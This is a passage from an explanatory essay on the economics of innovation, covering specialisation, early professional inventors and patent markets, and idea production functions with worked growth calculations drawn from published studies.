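The argument that growing knowledge makes experts narrower holds only if the amount a newcomer must learn keeps growing. Newcomers don't have to learn everything earlier generations knew, because a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. They can also learn from a good textbook in a month what took decades to discover.

Jones suggested that a scientific revolution might simplify a field and so ease the burden on newcomers. In the worked example, a theory that cut the depth from 60 to 40 would let each expert cover a quarter of the circle again instead of a sixth. He also accepted that better teaching could have the same effect without any change in the science. If students learned 50% more for the same cost, that would exactly offset a 50% rise in depth. Jones thought biology probably limits how fast people can learn, but that teachers'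 pay and course design could matter a great deal for growth.

Jones's model and his measure of depth make little allowance for knowledge that goes out of date. Ideas in the model stay in use for ever, and a tree of citations includes old patents whether or not anyone still needs to understand them. Jones measured the size of the trees on a logarithmic scale partly to reduce the weight of the most distant layers. The trends in age and team size don't have this problem, because they reflect what people still had to learn after textbooks and theories had improved. They suggest that between 1975 and 1999 knowledge grew faster than it was replaced or compressed, though this may not hold for later periods.

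In the 2010s, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced many older machine learning methods. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), researchers who kept closer to their earlier directions after 2013 published more papers, but the papers had less impact. The difference built up gradually over the decade. This suggests that old expertise lost value. Newcomers didn't necessarily have less to learn, though, since the new methods may have taken just as long to master.

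Narrow expertise can also make it harder for a whole field to change direction. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019 and found that those with more varied knowledge and contacts changed their research more. Hidalgo, quoted in Thought Economics, suggests that society gets round this because different teams take the lead, which lets it keep learning even though individuals, teams and firms all eventually reach a limit on how much knowledge they can hold.

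Tools compress knowledge in another way. Hidalgo's dentist has to know how to use an X-ray machine, but not how to build one. Dentists can know less about physics because specialists in X-ray machines do that work. As with the separate trades that grew out of Young's printing workshop, nobody has to learn everything, but more people depend on one another.

### When generalists do better

Even where specialists have become more common, generalists may be better at making discoveries. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili argue in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019) that this depends on how fast a field is changing. In a slow field, specialists run out of new ways to combine what they know, while generalists can borrow ideas from other fields. Specialists have the advantage when a field is changing quickly, because they understand and use new results sooner.

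They tested this on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which they date to 1989. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the rest of the world, because their government controlled foreign travel and stopped them publishing abroad. When the barriers fell, mathematicians elsewhere gained access to decades of results, far more of them in some subfields, such as integral equations, than in others. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him how much work Soviet mathematicians had done on such questions.

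Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who had published in only one of 33 subfields before the Soviet Union collapsed, and generalists as the 10% whose papers were spread most widely across subfields. They measured output by giving each paper one point plus one for each later citation. In the subfields that Soviet results affected less, specialists' output relative to generalists' fell by 22% after the collapse, to 0.78 times its earlier level. In the most affected subfields, this multiple was 83% higher, so specialists gained about 43% relative to generalists (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43).

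This design is stronger than most in this literature because the new knowledge arrived for reasons unrelated to the mathematicians' own choices. The two groups' relative output showed no sign of changing in this way before the collapse. Competition from Soviet emigrants is also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern held in Japan, which has no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians.

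These results support only part of the burden-of-knowledge argument. All 33 subfields rest on a large stock of older mathematics, yet specialists gained an advantage only where new results were arriving quickly. The rate at which knowledge grows may therefore matter as much as the amount that already exists. The kind of change matters too. The Soviet results built on what specialists in those subfields already knew, while deep learning displaced much of what earlier machine-learning researchers knew, and those who kept to their old directions lost influence.

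Biomedicine has rewarded specialists. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) compared the same researchers at different times and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in specialisation was associated with about 25.7% more citations per paper. The advantage shrank over researchers' careers but did not become a disadvantage. However, citations reward the individual, and specialists may receive more of them partly because they are better known in a small community.

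*The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, by Risha, Lin and colleagues, covers 2.8 million scientists and classes them as generalists if no single field, out of 292, accounts for half or more of their papers. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. Of the scientists with long enough records to follow, 77% remained either generalists or specialists throughout their careers. The decline must therefore have come largely from new generations starting out narrower, which fits Jones's assumption that people choose their breadth when they train.

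Risha and colleagues also compared teams that drew on several fields. Teams made up entirely of generalists were 31% more likely than teams of specialists to write highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later researchers cite without also citing the older work behind them. The gap remained after they allowed for team size, year and the members' career age. Breadth may not have caused the disruption, because people who stay generalists may be unusually talented or unusually willing to take risks.

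If breadth is the cause, the result is a problem for the claim that progress requires finer specialisation, but Jones's theory would predict it. In his model, each person loses ideas by becoming narrower, and teams supply the missing knowledge but not the lost ideas. Risha and colleagues think one person can link fields better than several people can. They left out teams that mixed generalists and specialists, so their comparison can't show whether one generalist on a team of specialists would be enough.

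## Did specialised inventors make invention faster?

Growing knowledge might lead experts to specialise more without making knowledge grow faster in turn. To find out whether specialisation also speeds up progress, economic historians have studied the periods when inventing first became a distinct occupation.

### Britain's first professional inventors

In the mid-eighteenth century, most mechanical inventions in Britain came from manufacturers improving their own trades. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, argues that a new group, who called themselves engineers, then began to specialise in design and invention. They had no standard qualification and belonged to no single industry, so Hanlon identified them in two ways. He used the occupations that inventors gave in British patents from 1700 to 1849, linking 11,243 patents by hand to about 8,300 people. He also compared the verbs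 in 439 engineers' entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* with those in the entries for manufacturers and for other people in science and technology. The most typical verb was "design" for engineers, "sell" for manufacturers and "publish" for the others.

Engineers hardly appear in the patent records before 1760. They were involved in about 10% of patents in the 1800s, 20% in the 1840s and 29% in the 1860s. They also produced more patents per person than any other group, and in more of the Patent Office's 147 technology categories.

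| Occupation, 1700–1849 | Patents per inventor | Technology categories per inventor |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| Esquires | 1.73 | 1.90 |
| Chemical manufacturers | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| Machinery and tool makers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Textile manufacturers | 1.46 | 1.39 |

Engineers' patents also seem to have been more valuable than manufacturers'. From 1852, owners had to pay £50 to keep a patent in force beyond three years, at a time when an average worker earned about £33 a year. Owners paid for only 18% of patents, but the rate was about 3 percentage points higher for engineers' patents.

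Engineers specialised in inventing but worked across many subjects. Joseph Bramah trained as a carpenter and installed water closets. He took out his first patents as a cabinet maker and those from 1795 onwards as an engineer. His later inventions included a hydraulic press, a beer engine, a machine for numbering banknotes and a fountain pen. Hanlon sees no conflict with Benjamin Jones's theory, because people may first have specialised in inventing and only later in particular fields. Even so, the engineers' success is evidence that dividing up tasks helps, and does little to show that progress requires narrower knowledge.

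The most inventive people may have been the ones who became engineers. To check this, Hanlon compared the same inventors before and after they first called themselves engineers. Afterwards they produced about 0.25 more patents a year, a large rise on an average of 0.32. But people could enter the records as engineers only by taking out a patent, so all of them had at least one in their first year. Leaving out that year reduces the gain to about 0.07, and Hanlon thinks the true figure lies between the two.

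The political scientist Vicky Fouka was not fully convinced by *The Rise of the Engineer*. In a discussion of the paper, she asked whether "engineer" was a catch-all for any productive and versatile inventor, and whether people adopted the label after their output had already risen. Comparing people with their earlier selves does not rule out the second possibility, since someone might well have started using the title during a run of good ideas.

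French engineers also patented more than other inventors, but their share of patents did not rise sharply between 1791 and 1843 as it did in Britain. Hanlon suggests that this may help explain Britain's lead. Fouka pointed out that total innovation in the two countries was not very different, which weakens the case that specialists made invention much faster. Patent counts are a rough guide, because France also granted patents for importing foreign technologies. In *Why Britain?*, Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2022) explain Britain's lead differently, arguing that its inventors worked in technologies more central to the network through which one innovation leads to others.

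### How a new profession could raise growth

Hanlon's model adds specialist inventors to Romer's model of growth. At first everyone works in production, and new ideas are by-products of that work. Technology improves slowly, and since inventors build on existing knowledge, each improvement makes full-time inventing more productive. Eventually some people find it worthwhile to learn the necessary skills and invent for a living. Technology then advances faster. The share of the population in research rises for a while before levelling off, and the economy settles into a higher rate of growth.

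Suppose, to simplify, that a full-time inventor's yearly output is worth £1 for every unit of existing knowledge, and that the inventor keeps half of that. If a workshop job pays £50 a year, inventing for a living becomes worthwhile once there are 100 units of knowledge. If weak property rights let the inventor keep only a quarter, the threshold rises to 200 units. Long or expensive training would also raise the threshold, and an economy may never reach it.

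The model shows how a change in the way people invent could have started modern growth, but it is not evidence that this happened, because it assumes that specialists are more productive. Fouka also questioned its assumption that people invent either full-time or not at all, since many patent holders look like part-time inventors.

### Skilled mechanics and the location of industry

Inventors also depended on other specialists to build their machines. In France, Jacques de Vaucanson invented a lathe with a slide rest, which holds the cutting tool steady, about forty years before Henry Maudslay did so in England, but nobody in France developed it further. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) argues that Britain's advantage was its supply of skilled metalworkers, such as watchmakers, toolmakers and iron founders. Insurers of early factories listed the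 machinery as "clockmaker's work", which accounted for £950 of the £2,950 insured at one textile mill in 1799. *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) also emphasises craftsmen who adapted and improved other people's inventions.

Kelly and colleagues tested this idea across the 41 counties of England. They used the share of men working in textiles in 1831 to measure how industrial each county had become. To measure earlier skills, they used the 1851 census to calculate the share of men aged 60 or over, born in each county, who were mechanics or toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. Skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70% of the variation in textile employment. Literacy, local banks and proximity to coal added little.

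By these estimates, a county with 10% more skilled men (1.1% of its men instead of 1%, say) would have had about 21% more of its men in textiles, while one with 10% higher wages would have had about 44% fewer. Low wages therefore mattered a great deal, and skills alone would not have been enough to attract the industry.

Some textile mills already existed in the 1790s, so the mills could have created the skills rather than the other way round. To address this, Kelly and colleagues looked at the cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker in the mid-eighteenth century, which they expected to be lower where there were already many metalworkers. They then estimated the effect of skills using only the differences in skills between counties that this earlier cost could predict, and got the same result.

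This method works only if the cost of an apprenticeship had no other connection with the later growth of textiles. It might have had one if, for example, apprenticeships were cheap in places where newcomers could easily enter any trade. The result is more credible because skills and low wages explained little about where people worked in shoemaking, clothing, food processing and woodworking, where techniques were changing little. This is what one would expect if mechanical skill mattered because it helped people use new machinery.

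But textile employment measures where industry grew and is only weak evidence of how fast people invented, because a county could gain many mills by adopting machines from elsewhere. The study is therefore better evidence that specialised skills helped people use inventions than that they sped up invention.

### Selling patents in order to keep inventing

American inventors in the early nineteenth century usually had to turn their ideas into products themselves, which left less time for inventing. *Inventive Activity and the Market for Technology in the United States, 1840-1920* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 1999) argues that a growing trade in patents let inventors hand this work to others. A law of 1836 had made patents safer to buy by requiring examiners to check that each invention was new. Patents granted each year rose from about 28 per million residents in the 1840s to about 325 in 1870–71.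 Inventors with ten or more patents over their careers received less than 5% of all patents before 1842, but 29% in 1870–71. Some of this increase would have happened without specialisation, because more people reach ten patents when patenting becomes more common.

Lamoreaux and Sokoloff also traced 561 inventors, all with surnames beginning with B, over fifty years each. Those who had sold their sampled patent to a company by the time it was granted averaged 28 patents over their careers, against about 8 for those who had not. This gap does not seem to arise simply from firms paying for their employees' applications. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff found that the most productive inventors were generally not employees of the companies that bought their patents, though from about 1900 more of them were officers or part-owners.

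Trading patents also required specialists. Lamoreaux and Sokoloff (2002), in *Intermediaries in the U.S. Market for Technology, 1870-1920*, found that registered patent agents and lawyers handled 30% of sale contracts in 1871 and 58% in 1911. In 1871, 61% of the contracts they handled were signed before the patent was granted, compared with 8% of those that buyers or sellers handled themselves. The diary of one New York agent, Edward Van Winkle, shows that in 1905 he spent most of each day meeting inventors and investors. This effort was a coordination cost in Becker and Murphy's sense, and it was worthwhile only if inventors gained more from the time it saved them.

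Lamoreaux and Sokoloff acknowledge that they could not directly test whether these agents sped up invention. Agents may also have gone where invention was already thriving. New England and the Middle Atlantic states had less than 30% of the population in 1880, but they had more than two thirds of the patent attorneys outside Washington in 1883.

### Universities, start-ups and large firms

In the early twentieth century, large companies such as General Electric and DuPont began to set up their own research laboratories. *Inventors, Firms, and the Market for Technology* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 1999) describes the change as difficult because companies knew how to buy inventions but had to learn how to manage inventors. By 2002, many large firms had cut back or closed their laboratories, and investors were funding small firms that sold or licensed their inventions, often to the same large firms.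 Lamoreaux and Sokoloff see this as a return to the nineteenth-century pattern. An OpenMind chapter that draws on research with the economists Ashish Arora and Andrea Fosfuri also stresses that independent parties have long traded technology.

Universities have become part of this division of labour. In medicine, for instance, a university laboratory may discover a promising molecule, a start-up may develop it, and a large company may run the final trials and sell the drug. Each can concentrate on what it does best, but the handovers can cause delays, so the system could produce more science and still take longer to turn it into products. A published discovery may need years of further work before anyone can use it. A start-up may lack the money or the range of skills to do that work, and a large firm that has closed its laboratory may have nobody who can judge whether the discovery is worth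 buying.

### What else could explain the pattern?

Rising demand could have led to both specialisation and faster invention. One historian Hanlon quotes thought Britain had too few large engineering works before 1760 to keep a body of trained engineers employed, much as Smith's village had too little carrying to support a porter. About 75% of major civil engineering projects between 1600 and 1760 were run by someone who had never run one before, compared with about 35% from then until 1830. In America, 80% to 90% of the patent sales recorded in the 1840s covered only part of the country, but by the 1870s fewer than 30% did, because better transport had created national markets. A larger market encourages people to invent whether or not they specialise, as in Kremer's example of the $1 million idea.

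Patent law is another possible cause, at least in America, where the boom followed the 1836 reform. Stronger patents could have drawn more people into inventing and led them to patent things they would otherwise have kept secret or given away. Patent law is less likely to explain the rise of British engineers, because Britain's patent laws hardly changed between 1700 and 1852. Crouch (2025), in *2025 Economics Nobel*, reads Joel Mokyr's history of the period as evidence that the spread of knowledge, rather than patents, mattered most.

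Better institutions and specialisation could both help explain faster invention. In Hanlon's model, secure property rights raise growth partly by making it worthwhile to become a professional inventor, so specialisation is one of the ways institutions have their effect.

Technology also changed the supply of skills, as Becker and Murphy's two-way model predicts. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* estimates that if an English county with no steam engines had acquired as many per person as the West Riding of Yorkshire, its share of unskilled workers would have fallen by 13 percentage points. Manchester's textile industry also helped make the city a world centre for machine tools in the 1820s. But van der Beek, Mokyr and Sarid find that, long before the Industrial Revolution, the availability of skilled wrights, who built mills and machinery, was shaping where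 English industry settled. Technology and the supply of skills therefore probably influenced each other.

Hanlon's evidence that specialising made individual inventors more productive is fairly good, but the direct effect on total invention was probably modest. Engineers averaged 2.07 patents each, against about 1.4 for other inventors, so about a third of engineers' patents were extra, beyond what they would have produced at the other inventors' rate. Engineers had a part in 20% of British patents in the 1840s, so the extra patents made up 6% or 7% of all British patents. This rough calculation leaves out the higher quality of engineers' patents and any later inventions that built on them. The number of people taking out patents grew far more, from about 650 in 1770–89 to about 4,200 in 1830–49, so most of the growth in British patenting came from having more inventors.

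## How much faster does progress go when there are more researchers?

Doubling the number of inventors may not double the pace of technological progress, since inventors can repeat one another's work or use up the easy inventions. Economists study this with an idea production function, an equation that relates the pace of progress to research effort and the existing level of technology.

### The equation and its history

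A common version is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, so dA/dt is how much technology improves in a year. R is research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers or by research spending. The constant δ covers anything else that makes research more or less productive, such as regulation. The duplication parameter, λ, is the percentage rise in the speed of progress from 1% more simultaneous effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.7 if λ is 0.75, because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

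The difficulty parameter, β, sets how fast further progress gets harder as technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ · R^λ / A^β.

If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they improve it by the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks. If β is above 1, the yearly amount shrinks too.

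In Romer's 1990 model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the growth rate is δR, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles it. Romer noted that if β were not 0, growth could fade as researchers left for manufacturing, but he saw "no evidence from recent history" that opportunities for research were diminishing.

Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had risen greatly while growth had not. The American economy has grown by about 2% a year on average for 200 years. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen roughly twentyfold with no lasting increase in the growth of technology. If technology was growing by 1.25% a year at the start, under Romer's equation it would be growing by 25% a year at the end.

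Jones's answer was to let β be greater than 0, which gives a semi-endogenous growth model. In this model, ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. Jones calls the effect "fishing out", as if researchers were catching fish from a closed pond. Crawford gives examples in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. Galileo made discoveries by rolling balls down slopes, while physicists now need instruments that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Simple devices such as the flying shuttle once multiplied what a textile worker could make, but a similar gain would be much harder now that the industry is so automated.

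The burden of knowledge is another reason for β to be high. Benjamin Jones's formula for steady growth has the same form as the one this equation implies, and in the accompanying example, narrower expertise raises β from 1 to 1.5.

A positive β does not mean growth must slow down. Crawford points out that ideas have presumably been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet growth has sped up over the long run because more people have looked for ideas, with better tools.

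### What ten times the effort would do

For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β. Otherwise the ratio between them, and therefore the growth rate, would change. If research effort grows at a rate g_R, then R^λ grows at λ·g_R, while A^β grows at β·g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λ · g_R / β.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, both from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. The formula uses only the growth rate of the number of researchers, so two economies whose research effort grows equally fast will end up with the same rate of technological growth, although the one with more researchers will have better technology.

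If research effort suddenly increases tenfold and then keeps growing by 4% a year, progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 10^0.75, or 5.6. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate gradually falls back towards 1.25%. The following figures come from solving the equation with these values.

| Years after the rise | Speed of progress, compared with no rise | Growth of technology per year | Level of technology, compared with no rise |
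|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 times | 7.0% | 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 3.2% | 1.4 times |
| 25 | 1.6 times | 2.0% | 1.7 times |
| 50 | 1.2 times | 1.5% | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 1.04 times | 1.3% | 2.0 times |

In the long run, technology is about 2.05 times (10^(λ/β)) as advanced as it would have been without the rise in the number of researchers. The gain is large but happens only once, and most of the extra speed is gone half a century after the rise.

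Making progress ten times as fast initially takes about 21.5 times the effort (10^(1/0.75)), because some work is duplicated. To stay ten times as fast, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that fitting a century of progress into a decade this way would need about 620 times the original effort by the end. If effort rose smoothly instead of starting with a jump, it would have to double roughly every year.

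These results depend on λ and β in different ways, but we can estimate only their ratio from a long period of steady growth. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 assuming a λ of 1, and at 2.4 assuming a λ of 0.75, and both pairs fit the history about equally well. With the first pair, a tenfold rise in effort makes progress ten times as fast at the start, but the extra speed fades sooner. After ten years progress is about 2.5 times as fast as it would have been, slightly below the figure in the table, and in the long run technology still only about doubles. Uncertainty about λ therefore matters most in the first few years after a large increase in research.

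### Chips, crops and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. To count researchers, they divided spending on research by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when such workers earn $100,000 counts as 100 "effective" researchers, even if it spends part of the money on equipment.

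Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping this up took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by 6% to 7% a year. According to Crawford, early chip-makers had to mechanise manual steps and stop the stencil for the circuit pattern from touching the chip, whereas chip-makers now work with features so small that individual atoms spoil the edges and electrons leak through barriers.

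Bloom and colleagues also found rising effort and falling research productivity in crop yields, medical research and data on individual firms. Clancy, whose *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this and related evidence, finds it striking that further improvement takes more and more effort across such varied fields. At the rate of decline Charles Jones cites, about 5% a year, research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every thirteen years.

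Ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. If λ is 1, β is the growth of effort divided by the growth of technology, which is about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 14% harder, but after more than twenty doublings, further progress was 18 times as hard. For the whole economy, a single doubling of technology makes further progress nearly nine times as hard. An extra thousand researchers could therefore have very different effects depending on where they worked, and a single β for "technology" is at best an average.

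Whether research productivity has fallen at all depends partly on the choice to measure progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the work, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Suppose plant breeders add two bushels an acre every year. That is 2% growth when the yield is 100 bushels, but 1% when it is 200. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders have become half as productive, although they add as much grain as before. The choice matters even more for chips, because each effective researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971.

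Percentages are still the right measure for Jones and Romer's question of what keeps living standards growing at a steady rate, but they don't reliably show whether researchers have become worse at making discoveries.

### Harder to find ideas, or harder to grow?

Bloom and colleagues measure technology in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Total factor productivity also varies with regulation, competition and the way firms use their resources. If researchers kept finding ideas as easily as ever but the economy made worse use of them, research productivity would appear to fall.

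Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), first released as a Census Bureau working paper in 2025. They matched American patents to confidential records of almost all private firms with employees from 1977 onwards. Their data show the same overall pattern as before, with research spending nearly tripling while the growth of sales per worker stayed roughly flat. They then looked separately at how well firms turned research into patents and patents into growth.

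Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. They fell among publicly listed firms, whose data earlier researchers had often relied on, but those firms own a shrinking share of patents. Because firms may have started patenting smaller ideas, Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both also rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back.

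When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and by nearly 5% in the 2010s. The link between patents and growth also seems to have strengthened. In 1977–82, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker, compared with 3.7 points in 2012–17. But the growth that firms had in common, after allowing for their patents, size and age, declined. Between 2007 and 2017, for instance, patenting firms' new patents predicted about 4 points of sales growth, but their sales hardly grew overall. Those years include a severe recession, so the shortfall may be due as much to weak demand as to any lasting change in how the economy uses ideas.

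These findings weaken Bloom and colleagues' explanation but do not refute it, partly because the two studies define research productivity differently. Suppose inventors with a fixed budget produce 100 patents a year. That adds 10% to a stock of 1,000 patents, but only 5% to a stock of 2,000. Patents per dollar have stayed the same, but percentage growth per dollar, which the idea production function describes, has halved. Fort and colleagues report that the national stock of patents has grown at an increasing rate. But research spending nearly tripled, so percentage growth per dollar still fell unless the growth rate nearly tripled too.

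Their results also contain some evidence that ideas did get harder to find. They estimated in 18 ways whether firms' patenting had declined after accounting for research inputs, and found a clear decline in only two. However, one of those two was the most straightforward comparison, between the number of patents and spending on research.

What more researchers could achieve depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that, if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding large numbers of researchers, including artificial ones, is the obvious way to speed up productivity growth. If something between the idea and the market is slowing growth, more ideas may help less than expected. Fort and colleagues suggest one possible obstacle, which is that very large firms have regained about 70% of breakthrough patents and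 may be keeping other firms from using or building on their ideas.

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the economist Philip Trammell lists several other proposed explanations for the falling return to research. Researchers may have spread out over a growing number of products, more of them may be working to capture existing profits, or red tape may have made each one less productive. His best guess is that rising difficulty accounts for most, but not all, of the fall.

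Red tape would reduce δ but need not affect β. The historical record would look the same, but adding researchers would have a very different effect. Suppose β is 0, λ is 0.75 and red tape reduces δ by 3% a year. Research effort growing by 4% a year would then just keep growth steady, as it does in the worked example. But a tenfold rise in effort would now make progress 5.6 times as fast permanently, because the easier ideas would not have been used up. Removing the red tape would also make growth accelerate without any new researchers. Red tape is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because studies of single technologies such as chips show that the physical problems did get harder.

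### How much do researchers get in one another's way?

The usual value of λ, 0.75, is more an assumption than a measurement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Charles Jones and John Williams as evidence that λ is above 0.5. If λ were 0.5, a tenfold rise in effort would at first make progress only 3.2 times as fast, and making progress ten times as fast would take a hundred times the effort.

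Some of what looks like duplication may be a fall in the average ability of researchers. If the most able people go into research first, expanding research means recruiting people who are less and less suited to it, and progress will rise by less than the headcount even if nobody repeats anyone else's work. Ekerdt and Wu estimated in 2024 that this accounts for about half of the apparent duplication. If so, λ should be closer to 1 for additional researchers who are as able as the existing ones. Ekerdt and Wu also expect this drag on research productivity to be temporary.

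Fort and colleagues more recently estimated something similar from research spending within firms. Their figures imply that a firm with ten times the research budget would have produced about 1.8 times as many patents in the late 1970s and 3 times as many in the 2010s. These estimates differ from λ because they leave out duplication between rival firms, which would make the national figure lower, and the help that firms get from one another's discoveries, which would make it higher. They may also reflect firms spending more on research when they already have promising ideas.

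Duplication also depends on how researchers choose what to work on. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The field grew, but its research narrowed after the 2017 introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of researchers' roughly 919,000 moves between subfields ended in AI. Lu and colleagues counted each noun in the papers' summaries as an idea. The number of ideas in use rose after each breakthrough and then fell back, more sharply after the Transformer than after a 2012 breakthrough.

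They conclude that the difficulty of discovery depends on how widely researchers spread their attention as well as on what is left to find. If this is right, λ and β are not fixed features of a field, and the same number of researchers could make faster progress by exploring more directions. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas. Researchers may use a narrower vocabulary because they have found an approach that works, and AI systems have kept improving rapidly as the vocabulary narrowed.

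### When the number of researchers stops growing

In a semi-endogenous model, growth lasts only as long as research effort keeps growing, which in the long run depends on population growth. Crawford cites United Nations projections that the world's population will stop growing by the end of the century, at perhaps eleven billion.

In the worked example, if research effort stopped growing today, technology's growth rate would fall from 1.25% a year to half that after about 33 years, and to about 0.3% after a century. By then technology would be about 1.8 times as advanced as today, compared with 3.5 times if growth had stayed at 1.25%. Progress would never stop, and technology would have no upper limit.

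If a shrinking population reduced the number of researchers by 1% a year, their total future effort would be finite. With the same values, technology would therefore approach a ceiling slightly below twice its present level. Charles Jones has drawn this conclusion from models of the same kind, in which living standards stagnate as the population shrinks towards zero. Technology would level off even if ideas did not get harder to find. In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth going for ever, but if their number fell by 1% a year from the same starting point, technology would level off at about 3.5 times its present level.

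Societies could put this off by moving more people into research. The world has roughly ten million researchers, just over 0.1% of its population, while Denmark's share is over 0.8%. If every country reached Denmark's share, there would be about seven times as many researchers. By the formula for the long-run effect, that would eventually make technology about 80% more advanced than otherwise, with most of the gain coming in the first fifty years. The gain would probably be smaller if Ekerdt and Wu are right that the most able people tend to go into research first.

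## How does the number of lines of innovation grow with the number of skilled people?

With seven times as many researchers, the number of lines of innovation could grow sevenfold, by less or by more, depending on how many researchers start new lines rather than join existing ones. This matters for growth because someone who starts a new line does not speed up the old ones, and someone who joins a team of 500 may add little to it.

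### A fixed team for every line

The simplest assumption is that each line needs a team of a fixed size. If R is the number of researchers and s is the size of a team, the number of lines is

L = R / s.

If each line of innovation has 500 people, a million researchers can run 2,000 lines and two million can run 4,000. Each line still has 500 people, so it improves no faster than before.

Product-proliferation models rest on this idea. Economists developed them in the 1990s as another way to explain why growth had not risen with research effort. Alwyn Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) set out one of the first. (Allyn Young, who wrote about the printing trades, was a different economist.) Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who had studied the history of merchant ships. Gilfillan noticed in 1935 that inventors often solve the same problem at about the same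 time by quite different means. James Watt thought his most elegant invention was the linkage that guided his steam engine's piston rod, but Gilfillan found 20 ways to do the same job in a 1901 book. Another book listed 18 radically different methods of contraception.

In Young's model, a firm has to pay a fixed cost, which includes research, before it can sell a product. A larger population means more customers and more profit to compete for, so new firms enter with their own products until each earns just enough to cover its costs. If a firm needs 100,000 customers to do that, a million people support ten products and two million support twenty. Each firm has as many customers as before, so it has no more reason to improve its product. People gain once from having more products to choose from, but quality keeps improving at the old rate. Subsidising all innovation by the same percentage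 would also increase the number of products without a lasting rise in growth. Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt published related models at about the same time.

Gilfillan's examples also show that it is hard to say what counts as a separate line of innovation. Different methods of contraception suit different people, but an engine builder needs only one way to guide a piston rod, so 19 of the 20 ways may have added very little.

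*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out evidence on both sides. Laincz and Peretto found in 2006 that the number of American firms had grown in step with the population, while the number of research workers per firm had stayed roughly stable. This matches the models' prediction if the number of firms is a reasonable proxy for the number of lines of innovation. But Bloom and colleagues' work on single technologies, such as chips, contradicts the assumption that a research team of fixed size produces steady progress.

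Aghion and colleagues try to reconcile the two findings. In their model, each firm improves its product until it runs out of ideas, and newcomers then replace that product with a new kind that has more room for improvement. Film cameras, for instance, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated reflex cameras. When engineers were running out of ways to improve film cameras, digital cameras gave them sensors and software to work on. Progress can therefore slow on every line without slowing overall.

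This works only if new products start near the current standard. In the worked case, a new product's quality is 87% of the average. If new products always started from the same level, people would lose the accumulated improvements whenever an old product disappeared, and long-run growth would again depend on a growing population. The assumption has some support, since newer American factories have tended to start out more productive than older ones did.

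The growth rate of consumption per person in this model is

g = n / (σ − 1) + q,

where n is population growth, σ is how easily one product can take the place of another, and q is how fast average quality improves. Aghion and colleagues set n at 1% and σ at 4, so the growing range of products contributes 0.33 percentage points a year. Quality contributes 1.67, which makes 2% in all. If the population stopped growing, the 0.33 would disappear, but quality would improve slightly faster because there would be fewer below-average newcomers. Growth would fall only to 1.78%. In a semi-endogenous model it would eventually fade away, so a great deal depends on which kind of model is right. These figures can't settle it, because Aghion and colleagues chose the model's parameters to produce 2% growth in the first place.

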